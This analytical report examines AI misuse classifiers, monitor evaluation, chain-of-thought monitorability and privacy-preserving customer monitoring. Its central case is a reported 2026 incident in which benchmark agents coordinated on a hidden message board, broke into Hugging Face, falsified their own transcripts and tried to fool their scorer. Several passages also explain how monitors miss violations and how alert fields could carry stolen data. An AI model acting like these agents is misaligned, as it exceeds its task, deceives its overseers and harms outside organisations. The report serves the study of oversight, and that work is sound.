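If the final score is too high, the system blocks the rest of the response. On a collection of past attacks, the probe and the classifier agreed less closely than two text classifiers did, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than either alone. Hossain and colleagues found that language-model judges from different companies make many of the same errors. The Anthropic result suggests that a second monitor may add more information if it examines a different kind of evidence.

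### What escalation saves

A first stage that only escalates can be allowed to make many more mistakes than one that refuses. Cunningham and colleagues tested the final system in a "shadow deployment" during December 2025, in which it scored real traffic without affecting the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. If the probe had refused everything it flagged, customers would have received 110 times as many refusals.

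The savings in computation follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose the second stage costs 1 unit for each exchange it examines. In the researchers' first two-stage design, the first stage was a smaller language model that cost about a third of a unit and escalated about 10% of exchanges. The average cost per exchange was

> 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units

The first stage accounted for about 77% of this computation because it had to read everything. A probe uses almost no computation and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. The final system uses about one-fortieth of the computation needed to run the original exchange classifier on all traffic.

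| System | Computation (earlier version = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, small language model first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that the refusal rate fell from the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's original classifiers in 2025. However, the version of that system in their own comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, which makes the improvement much smaller. The two-stage system without a probe refused even less than the final one, so the probe's clearest advantage is its lower cost. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, so scientists may face a disproportionate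 share of the extra checks.

Real requests for help with weapons are probably rare, so most refusals may still be mistaken. If one exchange in 100,000 were such a request, at most 2% of the 500 refusals could be justified. That error rate may be acceptable, because a wrongly refused customer loses an answer but doesn't face an accusation or have a person read the conversation.

The last column comes from tests where people tried to defeat each system. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found one such attack on the final system in about 198,000 attempts, and 13 on the earlier version in 695,000. These counts are small enough that, if the two systems were equally robust and the attempts were independent, the final system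 would do at least this well about 15% of the time.

No tester found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions. Testers also found none against the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the testing programme later found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic's original classifiers added 23% to computing costs, similar to the 20% that OpenAI reports for its August system. If the earlier version in the table also added about 23%, Anthropic's final system would add less than 1%. OpenAI's design isn't necessarily wasteful, because its investigators may have to reconstruct what an agent did over a long session, while Anthropic's system looks for help with a few kinds of weapon in a conversation.

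### How many true cases reach a person?

GovAI argues that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published enough for outsiders to judge how effective their offline monitoring of their own agents is overall. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript, and Anthropic doesn't report how many reach human reviewers.

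A monitor's detection rate could be much higher than the share of attacks that people identify, because later stages can miss attacks the monitor flagged. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, later filters keep 70% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the ones they receive. People would then correctly identify only about 50% of the attacks, even though the company could truthfully report a detection rate of 90%.

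The tests of Anthropic's customer-facing classifiers avoid this problem. Testers attacked the complete system, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer got past both stages. For internal agents, the final stage is a human reviewer, so a similar test would have to include the reviewers.

OpenAI offered different evidence for its March system, noting that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others they had not. If employees noticed misbehaviour at random, the share of their reports that the monitor caught would estimate the share of all misbehaviour it catches. GovAI objects that employees may notice only the obvious cases, which are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Flagging all of those cases is weak evidence that the monitor would catch subtle sabotage.

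GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor in each kind of deployment and the delay between an attack and its detection. It also asks for the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, and the share of those that the reviewers escalate. The last two figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, so GovAI asks companies to make sure of this.

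OpenAI's later publications describe coverage in more detail and give delays for the Hugging Face replay and the September incident. Diario TI reports that OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but that the October account contains no detection rates. OpenAI said that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, partly because it had optimised the instructions for Sol. Without the rates, we can't tell whether even the best monitor catches most attacks.

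Misbehaviour that monitors miss is hard to count because it leaves no flag to review. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that its findings depend on which failures the monitors can detect. Rare failures may also appear only after long observation.

The random 5% sample in the October system can reveal some of the violations that the probes miss. If the probes missed 40, the sample would contain two of them on average, and OpenAI could multiply the number found by 20 to estimate the total. But there is about a 13% chance that the sample would contain none. The estimate would also be too low if the reviewer missed the same violations as the probes.

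OpenAI also uses AI "auditors" that change tasks and environments to provoke misbehaviour, then checks whether its safeguards detect it. This lets the company count what the monitors miss, as in controlled tests of drug-detection dogs, but only among the kinds of misbehaviour the auditors manage to provoke.

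## What do logs and model internals add, and can they be trusted?

The later stages of these systems use transcripts, reasoning and network logs to work out what a flag means. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, is a useful test of that evidence. Hugging Face investigated it, as did the company whose agents were responsible and a team of outside evaluators.

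### The order of discovery

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company already attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a security tool alerted OpenAI staff on 19 July to unusual requests inside the company's research systems. The staff traced the requests to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. At first they saw no connection with Hugging Face.

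On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response.

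An earlier sign came on 27 June, when an alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal software store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the store crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the store offline and replaced it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

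In June, the responders investigated further and largely understood what they found, but left the run going. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate how significant the agents' messages were. Pausing the run would have meant losing some computing time, but it would not have required knowing the agents' motives.

### What only the internal records could show

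In its later technical timeline, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attacker, partly from logs the attacker had left on a code sandbox. It described the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent" driven by several OpenAI models. OpenAI's records showed that about 700 agents had taken part. Hugging Face could not have inferred the number of agents from the number of actions, because one agent can carry out thousands.

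| Question | Hugging Face's evidence | OpenAI's internal records |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an AI system? | Yes, by 16 July | Yes |
| Whose was it? | A server name and an outside account | The same account, and matching credentials |
| How many agents took part? | One agent, in its description | About 700 |
| How did they coordinate? | Not established | Through an improvised message board |
| Why did they do it? | Apparently to find test answers | Mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to Wijk and colleagues |

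OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them had used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

Over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack, but the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. The first figure describes agents that had found the board and the second describes the whole test, so neither measures how likely an agent would be to attack in other circumstances.

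Accounts of the agents' motive also differ. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and OpenAI's August report gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who read samples of the agents' reasoning and used AI to analyse the rest, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the automated scorer.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They had already worked out what answers to submit, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. An investigator with only outside traces would have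 had little chance of guessing this motive, because it rested on a false belief.

The evidence for this motive is suggestive but not conclusive. An AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. Asked to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they note that the two motives are often hard to separate.

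The role of the impossible tasks is better supported. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

### Missing and altered records

The outside investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. A sample that small is compatible with a true share of about 4% to 48%, but OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

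OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The final collection of about 1,300 covered just over 90% of the board's activity. The additional records showed, among other things, that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

Agents had found ways to make a transcript show a false result, or show one command when another had run. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained clear examples. The examples investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". But the AI classifier that searched for falsified commands missed several known cases, and more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

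This seems to conflict with OpenAI's report that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. OpenAI may have meant different logs, or attempts during training. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing their own, and neither report explains the discrepancy.

The message board may also be an imperfect record. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access that might have let them edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues found only failed attempts to do so, and think significant changes are unlikely. The records of earlier messages are less exposed to this risk. The agents' earlier board was wiped from the live system when OpenAI replaced the compromised software store on 6 July, but OpenAI had already taken the old store offline and preserved its storage. OpenAI's report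 quotes a message from May.

### What chain of thought adds

Commands can show that an agent entered another company's systems, but not whether it recognised that this was outside its task, which the chain of thought often can show. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This rules out the explanation that the agent thought it had permission.

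The agents were frank in their reasoning even while planning to falsify their commands. They seem to have assumed the scorer would not read it. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought. If so, an agent that expected a monitor to read its reasoning might write something less useful.

OpenAI has developed tests of how much a monitor can learn from reasoning text. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a property of an agent's behaviour from such information. Monitorability can be poor because the reasoning leaves out something relevant or the monitor can't understand it.

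A model's written reasoning can be useful to a monitor without being complete. For example, a model may multiply two large numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation. Guan and colleagues therefore measure whether the text lets a monitor reach the right conclusion, not whether it describes everything the model computed.

They use three kinds of test. Intervention tests change something about a task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can detect the effect on the model's behaviour. Process tests concern how the model reached its answer, and outcome-property tests concern a feature of the result. The score combines the monitor's success on positive and negative cases:

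> g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of other cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

However, two monitors with the same score can differ greatly in the share of their flags that are correct. A monitor that detects 90% of violations with a false-positive rate of 1% scores 0.891, and so does one that detects 99% with a false-positive rate of 10%. If one session in 10,000 is prohibited, about 0.9% of the first monitor's flags are correct, compared with 0.1% of the second's.

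The intervention tests also have to allow for behaviour that would have happened anyway. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 20% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one. The hint explains only 30 of those 50 percentage points, or 60% of the wrong answers. A monitor shouldn't be expected to find the hint's influence in the other 40%, so the score accounts for this.

Random variation can make a useless hint look influential. Guan and colleagues sample each task 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. If the intervention has no effect, the runs with it will still show more of the behaviour about half the time. The original method kept all of these cases and penalised the monitor for failing to detect an effect that didn't exist.

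The new method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a task shows a clear enough effect to include and the other 40% to calculate the score, so lucky results that get a task included don't also inflate its score. OpenAI reports no score if fewer than 10% of the tasks show a usable effect.

The change removed an apparent fall in monitorability during one training run. The test was for sandbagging, when a model deliberately performs below its ability. Later in training, the model had largely stopped responding to the prompts meant to cause sandbagging, so there was little for the monitor to detect. The old score made this look as though the model's reasoning had become less revealing.

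OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The score may have fallen because the reasoning contains less relevant information, because the reasoning is harder for the monitor to interpret, or because the test had too few usable cases, as in the sandbagging example. Either of the first two causes would make an absence of flags less reassuring, but neither would show that Astra was deliberately hiding anything.

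OpenAI's published charts for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, come from a monitor that read only the chain of thought, so they don't show how much reasoning adds to what a monitor could detect from actions. Measuring that would require running the same monitor on actions alone and then on actions and reasoning together. The difference probably depends on the violation, because the commands show when a database has been deleted, but a deliberately poor answer may look like an honest mistake.

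### Activation classifiers on unfamiliar data

An activation classifier doesn't depend on what a model writes, so it could help if chains of thought become less informative. But it may respond to features that happen to accompany violations in its training examples. A classifier trained on transcripts of data theft might recognise the topic of data theft rather than the decision to steal.

In the leak-detection study described earlier, *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, the false-positive rate was meant to be 5% but reached 29% on the test data. Suppose such a classifier detects 90% of violations and one episode in 100 is a violation. About 15% of its flags would be correct at the intended false-positive rate, but only about 3% at the actual rate.

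In Anthropic's trial on real conversations, the probe escalated far more exchanges than the complete system would have refused. This also suggests that a probe score alone would be a poor basis for accusing a customer. Like the drug-detection dog's alert in *Florida v. Harris*, the score doesn't show what triggered it.

Investigators may also be unable to obtain activations after an incident. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and said that its researchers no longer had access to it. Even with the model, investigators would have needed the exact inputs to recompute the activations, and most of the transcripts had small gaps. A developer that wants to use probe scores as evidence therefore needs to save them as the model runs, along with the version of the probe and the text it scored.

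### When a second look confirms an error

A reviewer who knows that a transcript was flagged may expect to find a violation, so the review may not be independent of the flag, though people often treat it as if it were. In the earlier example, 45 of the 145 transcripts contain violations and 100 do not. If reviewers who don't know why they received a transcript recognise 90% of violations and wrongly confirm 5% of innocent cases, they would confirm about 41 real violations and make 5 false findings. If knowing about the flags raised the rate of wrong confirmations to 30%, there would be 30 false findings, and more than 40% of the confirmed cases would be wrong.

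Reviewers can also be too inclined to judge an agent innocent. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description. The AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer then reinforced the mistake by suggesting that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the action.

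About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly reviewing its own conduct. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

Another error is to treat suspicious reasoning as a prohibited act. One agent on the message board worked out that another was probably uploading malicious data to Hugging Face, and decided to stay out of it. Its reasoning discussed hacking because it was declining to take part. Another agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but checked with the other agents first. It dropped the idea after one objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get access. A monitor that looked only for talk of social engineering would have flagged both the agent that proposed the email and the one that objected. Both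 had probably done other things wrong, but neither sent the email.

An agent's wording can also mislead in smaller ways. One agent wrote that it could use a "less suspicious" method. According to an AI reviewer, it was trying to get past an automated filter, although the phrase sounds like a plan to deceive people. Evading a filter may still be prohibited, but that is different from deceiving a person.

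The count of suspicious cases also depends on how reviewers define them. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other kinds of interference with the scorer. Reviewers can limit this problem by writing down what counts as a violation before they begin. They can also mix flagged transcripts with unflagged ones, and record what the agent did before deciding whether it broke a rule.

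### What counts as corroboration

Good corroboration comes from evidence that would probably look different if the suspicion were wrong, and that doesn't share the original signal's likely errors. The credentials that linked OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face meet this standard because the two companies found them in separate investigations, which would be very unlikely if the incidents were unrelated. The shared outside account and the server name made a coincidence even less likely.

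The date the attack ended is similarly well supported. Hugging Face says it cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, OpenAI dates the last significant attack to the same day, and the transcripts show agents losing access then.

An investigator can check a single agent by comparing its reasoning with its commands, and its commands with their effects. If the reasoning describes a plan to copy a file, the transcript should show the command and a network log should show the data leaving. A falsified transcript may fail this comparison. When one agent tested a falsification method on a command that should have created a file, the transcript showed a false result, but the file did not exist. These checks work best with a record the agent can't change, such as a log kept on a separate system.

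Another reading of the same transcript by the same model adds much less, since both readings can miss the same things. The two August reports are also not fully independent, because both relied on OpenAI's records and OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside team's work. OpenAI also set the dates the outside team could examine and could remove non-public information from the team's report. The team says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the team's conclusions.

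The agents' motive is the least corroborated of the main findings, because the evidence for it is largely their own words and an AI model's classification of them. Researchers could test it by giving similar agents the same impossible tasks in a secure environment and truthfully telling half of them that nobody would check their transcripts. If the agents mainly wanted to fool that check, far fewer in the informed group should try to learn about the scorer. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations, which could take weeks or months, to establish whether training caused such behaviour and whether agents would go further in other circumstances.

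## Can customers' content be checked without the provider's staff reading it?

A developer can usually read its own agents' transcripts, but a provider investigating a customer may have none to read, because many customers can't let an outside company store their conversations. Yet the provider may have to compare many requests to recognise misuse, as in the case of the missile software written in Yemen.

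Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of working, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will work.

A provider can catch some of these attacks without keeping any content. Even for customers with zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it could notice that one account had triggered them 200 times in an hour. But this doesn't help when no single request triggers them.

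Customers have good reasons not to let a provider store their content. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many businesses must follow strict rules on who may see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or non-public information. If they let another company hold such data, they have to notify their own customers and update contracts. Stored conversations can also end up in court. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says that a copyright lawsuit with the New York Times compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats.

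### Three arrangements

Anthropic's first approach was to store the conversations itself. The 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and applies to Claude Fable 5 and other models of similar ability. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company had predicted the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same.

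OpenAI took a different approach with Private Safety Processing, previewed in August, which sends OpenAI a short alert without the underlying content. The conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys its staff don't have. iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов* (2026) reports that the rollout began in September. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper that month but appears not to have published one by late November.

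Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. Customers must still keep their conversations for 30 days, but they can store them in their own cloud accounts. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use its Fable models with zero data retention, so for nearly three months it accepted weaker detection of attacks spread over many requests from these customers.

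| | 30-day retention (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | EFS (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company that sells the access | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted on OpenAI's | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
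| What the automated check reads | Prompts and responses from the past 30 days | Related interactions | A rolling window of stored traffic |
| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations | The alert's category and severity | An alert and data about the case, but no conversations |
| Who reviews a flag | A small group of approved Anthropic staff | The customer | The customer |
| How the customer contests it | The published policy describes no procedure | It can appeal and choose to share content | It reports its findings to Anthropic |

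OpenAI's rule against staff access has one exception for possible child sexual abuse images, which staff review because the law requires the company to report them.

These protections also don't cover every customer or every kind of data. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's system excludes consumer ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic offers EFS only to eligible organisations. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests made through the Messages API, the main interface for sending prompts to Claude. It doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the agents. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says transcripts of those sessions are stored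 until the customer deletes them, so a company could use EFS for its ordinary requests and still leave its agents' transcripts with Anthropic.

### One flagged case

Suppose a thief steals an API key from a bank that uses EFS. On Monday the thief asks Claude to list the bank's internal servers, on Wednesday to test some passwords, and on Friday to compress a folder of customer records. A bank employee might have a good reason to make any one of these requests.

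Anthropic's usual safeguards check each request as it arrives, and in this example they let all three through. The system then writes an encrypted record to the bank's cloud account and deletes its temporary copies. Exame reports that the record can include the model's reasoning as well as the prompts and responses.

Monitoring software later decrypts the stored records and looks for patterns across them. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the software runs "occasional 15-minute scans". If the scans are far apart, the thief may finish before the software connects the three requests.

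If the software detects the pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the report includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses. The bank can retrieve it from its cloud storage or feed it into the system its security team uses for other alerts. Anthropic also receives an alert, but Turow said the company cannot access the related data.

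The bank's security team then has to find out what happened. Abdullahi writes that the team reviews the flagged transcripts, but Exame reports, based on Anthropic's documentation, that customers' staff can't directly read the stored records. Both accounts could be right if the team uses the ID numbers to find the same sessions in the bank's own logs. A bank without such logs would then have no easy way to check an alert. The provider may lock the records because they contain the model's reasoning, which it may not want to reveal in full.

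In this example, the team sees that the requests came from an unfamiliar address and that the employee who owns the key didn't make them. It replaces the key, checks whether any records left the bank, and reports back to Anthropic. The thief loses access, and nobody at Anthropic has read the bank's data.

The outcome depends on the bank responding quickly. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer now has to provide the staff who handle alerts. A large bank may have people on duty all night, but a small company could leave an alert unread over a weekend, and Anthropic couldn't read the transcript on its behalf.

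### Customer-held keys

Encryption protects stored records only from people who lack the key. If the provider holds the key, a dishonest employee or a court order could still expose the content. If the customer holds it instead, the monitoring software has to request access from the customer's key service each time it decrypts a record. The customer can log these requests and withdraw permission.

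But the software has to decrypt the text to check it, and the key doesn't limit what the software does next. The software could in principle copy a conversation and send it elsewhere, so a customer has to trust whoever wrote it and whoever runs it.

EFS sometimes divides this trust between two companies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* reports that when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's equivalent service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves the cloud company's environment. Anthropic would then need the cloud company's help, or a hidden function in the software, to obtain a transcript. Many customers already trust the cloud company with their other data.

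Customer-held keys also let the customer stop the monitoring. If a company, or an intruder in its cloud account, withdraws permission, the monitoring software can no longer read anything. The provider shouldn't treat the resulting lack of alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong. It could refuse further requests until the software regains access, but Anthropic didn't explain in its September announcement how it would respond.

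### Hardware that proves what it is running

Customers could rely less on promises if they could check which program was handling their data. Confidential computing makes this possible by running the program in a sealed part of a computer that the operator's other software can't read. The check itself, called remote attestation, works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and publishes a certificate that lets others recognise its signatures.
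2. When the program loads, the chip calculates a fingerprint, a short number that would change if anyone altered the program.
3. The customer's computer sends a random number. The chip signs it together with the fingerprint, which shows that the answer is new and not a copy of an old one.
4. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs.
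5. If both are correct, the customer's computer sends its data, encrypted so that only the sealed program can read it.

Checking the program's fingerprint prevents a provider from secretly replacing an approved monitor with one that copies transcripts. But the fingerprint shows only which program is running, so someone still has to examine the program to confirm that it does what the provider promised. An approved program could contain a mistake, or its legitimate output could also reveal private information.

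*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitors among the things users still have to trust. Sealed hardware also doesn't hide the size and timing of encrypted packets, which McDonald and Bar Or used to infer what people had asked a chatbot about.

Updates make the check harder to use. A provider may need to change its monitor every week as attackers find new methods, and each change produces a new fingerprint. If customers accept every update automatically, the provider can install almost anything, but if they examine each one first, they may run an outdated monitor for weeks. A public list of approved versions helps because the provider can't give one customer a special version without leaving a record that others can see.

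OpenAI is testing a service called Private Inference. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), it processes customers' prompts and responses in isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify. On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot with a small group of businesses. Under zero data retention, a provider stores nothing but can still see a conversation while the model is processing it. Private Inference would close that gap. Any safety check that needs the content would also have to run inside the isolated hardware or in another environment the customer trusts.

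Outsiders have little to evaluate so far. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the technical design, the customers taking part or a launch date. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team building this infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and security incidents among the challenges of such designs.

Cryptography could in theory remove the need to trust the hardware, because some methods let a computer process data without decrypting it. But *OpenPcc* (2026) concludes that the extra computation has so far made these methods impractical for large language models.

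### Limiting what staff can read

Anthropic keeps conversations in readable form for 30 days, so it relies on rules and records to limit staff access to them. Only approved reviewers can open a conversation, through a controlled path, and Anthropic says they can't suppress or change the log of what they open. Eligible organisations can also add audit logs that show them when reviewers open conversations.

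A common way to protect such a log is to put a fingerprint of each entry in the next one. If someone deletes or changes an entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The system should also send copies of the latest fingerprint to someone outside the company, since a person who controls the whole log could otherwise rebuild it with matching fingerprints.

Logging each time a reviewer opens a transcript discourages improper access but doesn't prevent it. The log doesn't show whether the reviewer had a good reason, and someone has to read the log to notice a problem. It also misses anyone who reaches the data by another route, such as an engineer who copies the underlying storage.

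Two-person approval can prevent some improper access. A reviewer gives a reason for opening a transcript, which stays locked until a second person agrees. This protects customers from one curious or bribed employee, but not from two who cooperate or from an approver who agrees to everything. It works better if the approver comes from another team and the system opens only the session named in the request. Anthropic's retention policy doesn't mention a second approver.

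Automatic deletion limits how much a thief or dishonest employee can take at any one time. But Anthropic may keep conversations flagged by its safety systems for up to two years instead of the usual 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention. A mistaken flag can therefore expose an innocent customer to the risk of theft for much longer, even if nobody ever reads the conversation.

Deleting records also limits what a monitor can find. If the thief at the bank waited 31 days between requests, a monitor with 30 days of records would never see two of them together. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't explained why it chose 30 days. Keeping records longer would help a monitor catch some slower attacks, but would also increase the harm from a data breach.

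Anthropic has another tool, Clio, for studying many conversations without staff reading them individually. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio then groups similar conversations, and a model summarises each group. Clio discards groups that are too small, and another automated check looks for any remaining private information. When Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024, it said Clio had uncovered a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation had broken Anthropic's rules.

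Clio is less useful for finding a lone attacker, because it leaves out small groups to protect individuals and may therefore leave out the only customer asking about a particular weapon. It has to process the original conversations, so it can't analyze content the provider never stored. Customers also have to trust the model to leave out identifying details, which can be hard when an unusual project is enough to identify a company.

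### When the customer is the suspect

Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know about a stolen key or a dishonest employee, and it knows much better than Anthropic which activity is normal. But if the bank's managers ordered the prohibited activity, the flag goes to the people responsible. They can call it a false alarm, delete their own logs and move the work to another provider.

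Neither company relies entirely on the customer's honesty. OpenAI can use an alert to decide on a sanction, and Anthropic receives its own copy of each alert. Both limit these arrangements to eligible customers, which should keep out many criminals, and both check requests as they arrive. These measures reduce the risk, but a provider that can't read the transcripts still has trouble telling a dishonest customer from an unlucky one.

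Partial signals can give the provider a reason to ask questions, for example if a customer dismisses 40 serious alerts in a row while similar companies confirm a third of theirs. The provider could then require an outside reviewer, such as a law firm already permitted to see the customer's confidential material, to examine the flagged sessions. This would keep the provider's staff away from the content without leaving the customer to judge itself.

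Detailed alerts can also help a dishonest customer avoid detection. The customer could send 20 versions of the same request, see which led to a Safety Case, and use the others. Delaying the alerts or making them vaguer would make this harder, but it would also hinder an honest customer trying to stop a thief.

Even honest reviewers may be less effective when each customer has its own. Suppose 1,000 customers each receive ten false alerts a year, and 20 of those customers also receive a real one. A central team would see all 20 real cases and learn to recognise them. At the other 980 customers, reviewers would see only false alerts and might stop taking them seriously. Separate storage could also hide an attack that uses keys stolen from several customers, since each customer's records would contain only part of it. The provider might still notice similar alerts at the same time, but it couldn't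 compare the conversations behind them.

### What an alert reveals

An alert can be sensitive even if it includes none of the customer's content. If a drug company triggers several alerts about biological weapons, the provider may guess that it is working with a dangerous virus. An alert about stolen credentials at a listed bank could reveal a security breach before the bank has told its investors.

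The effect on privacy depends on what the monitor looks for. An alert for "possible cyberattack" reveals little about a conversation, but one for "discusses buying a competitor" would by itself expose a business secret. OpenAI describes its alerts as narrowly defined, and Anthropic says that EFS looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. Customers can judge these claims better if they can see the full list of categories and learn about changes in advance.

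A compromised monitor could also use alerts to smuggle out data. Suppose each alert has one of eight categories and one of four severity levels. That gives 32 combinations, so each alert can carry five bits of information, and 16 alerts could transmit a random 12-character password. Stealing data this way would be slow, and it would be conspicuous if the customer received a copy of every alert and checked for ones that didn't match any real activity. Limiting the number of alerts would slow the theft further, but a real attack might produce more alerts than the limit allows.

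### Correcting a false flag

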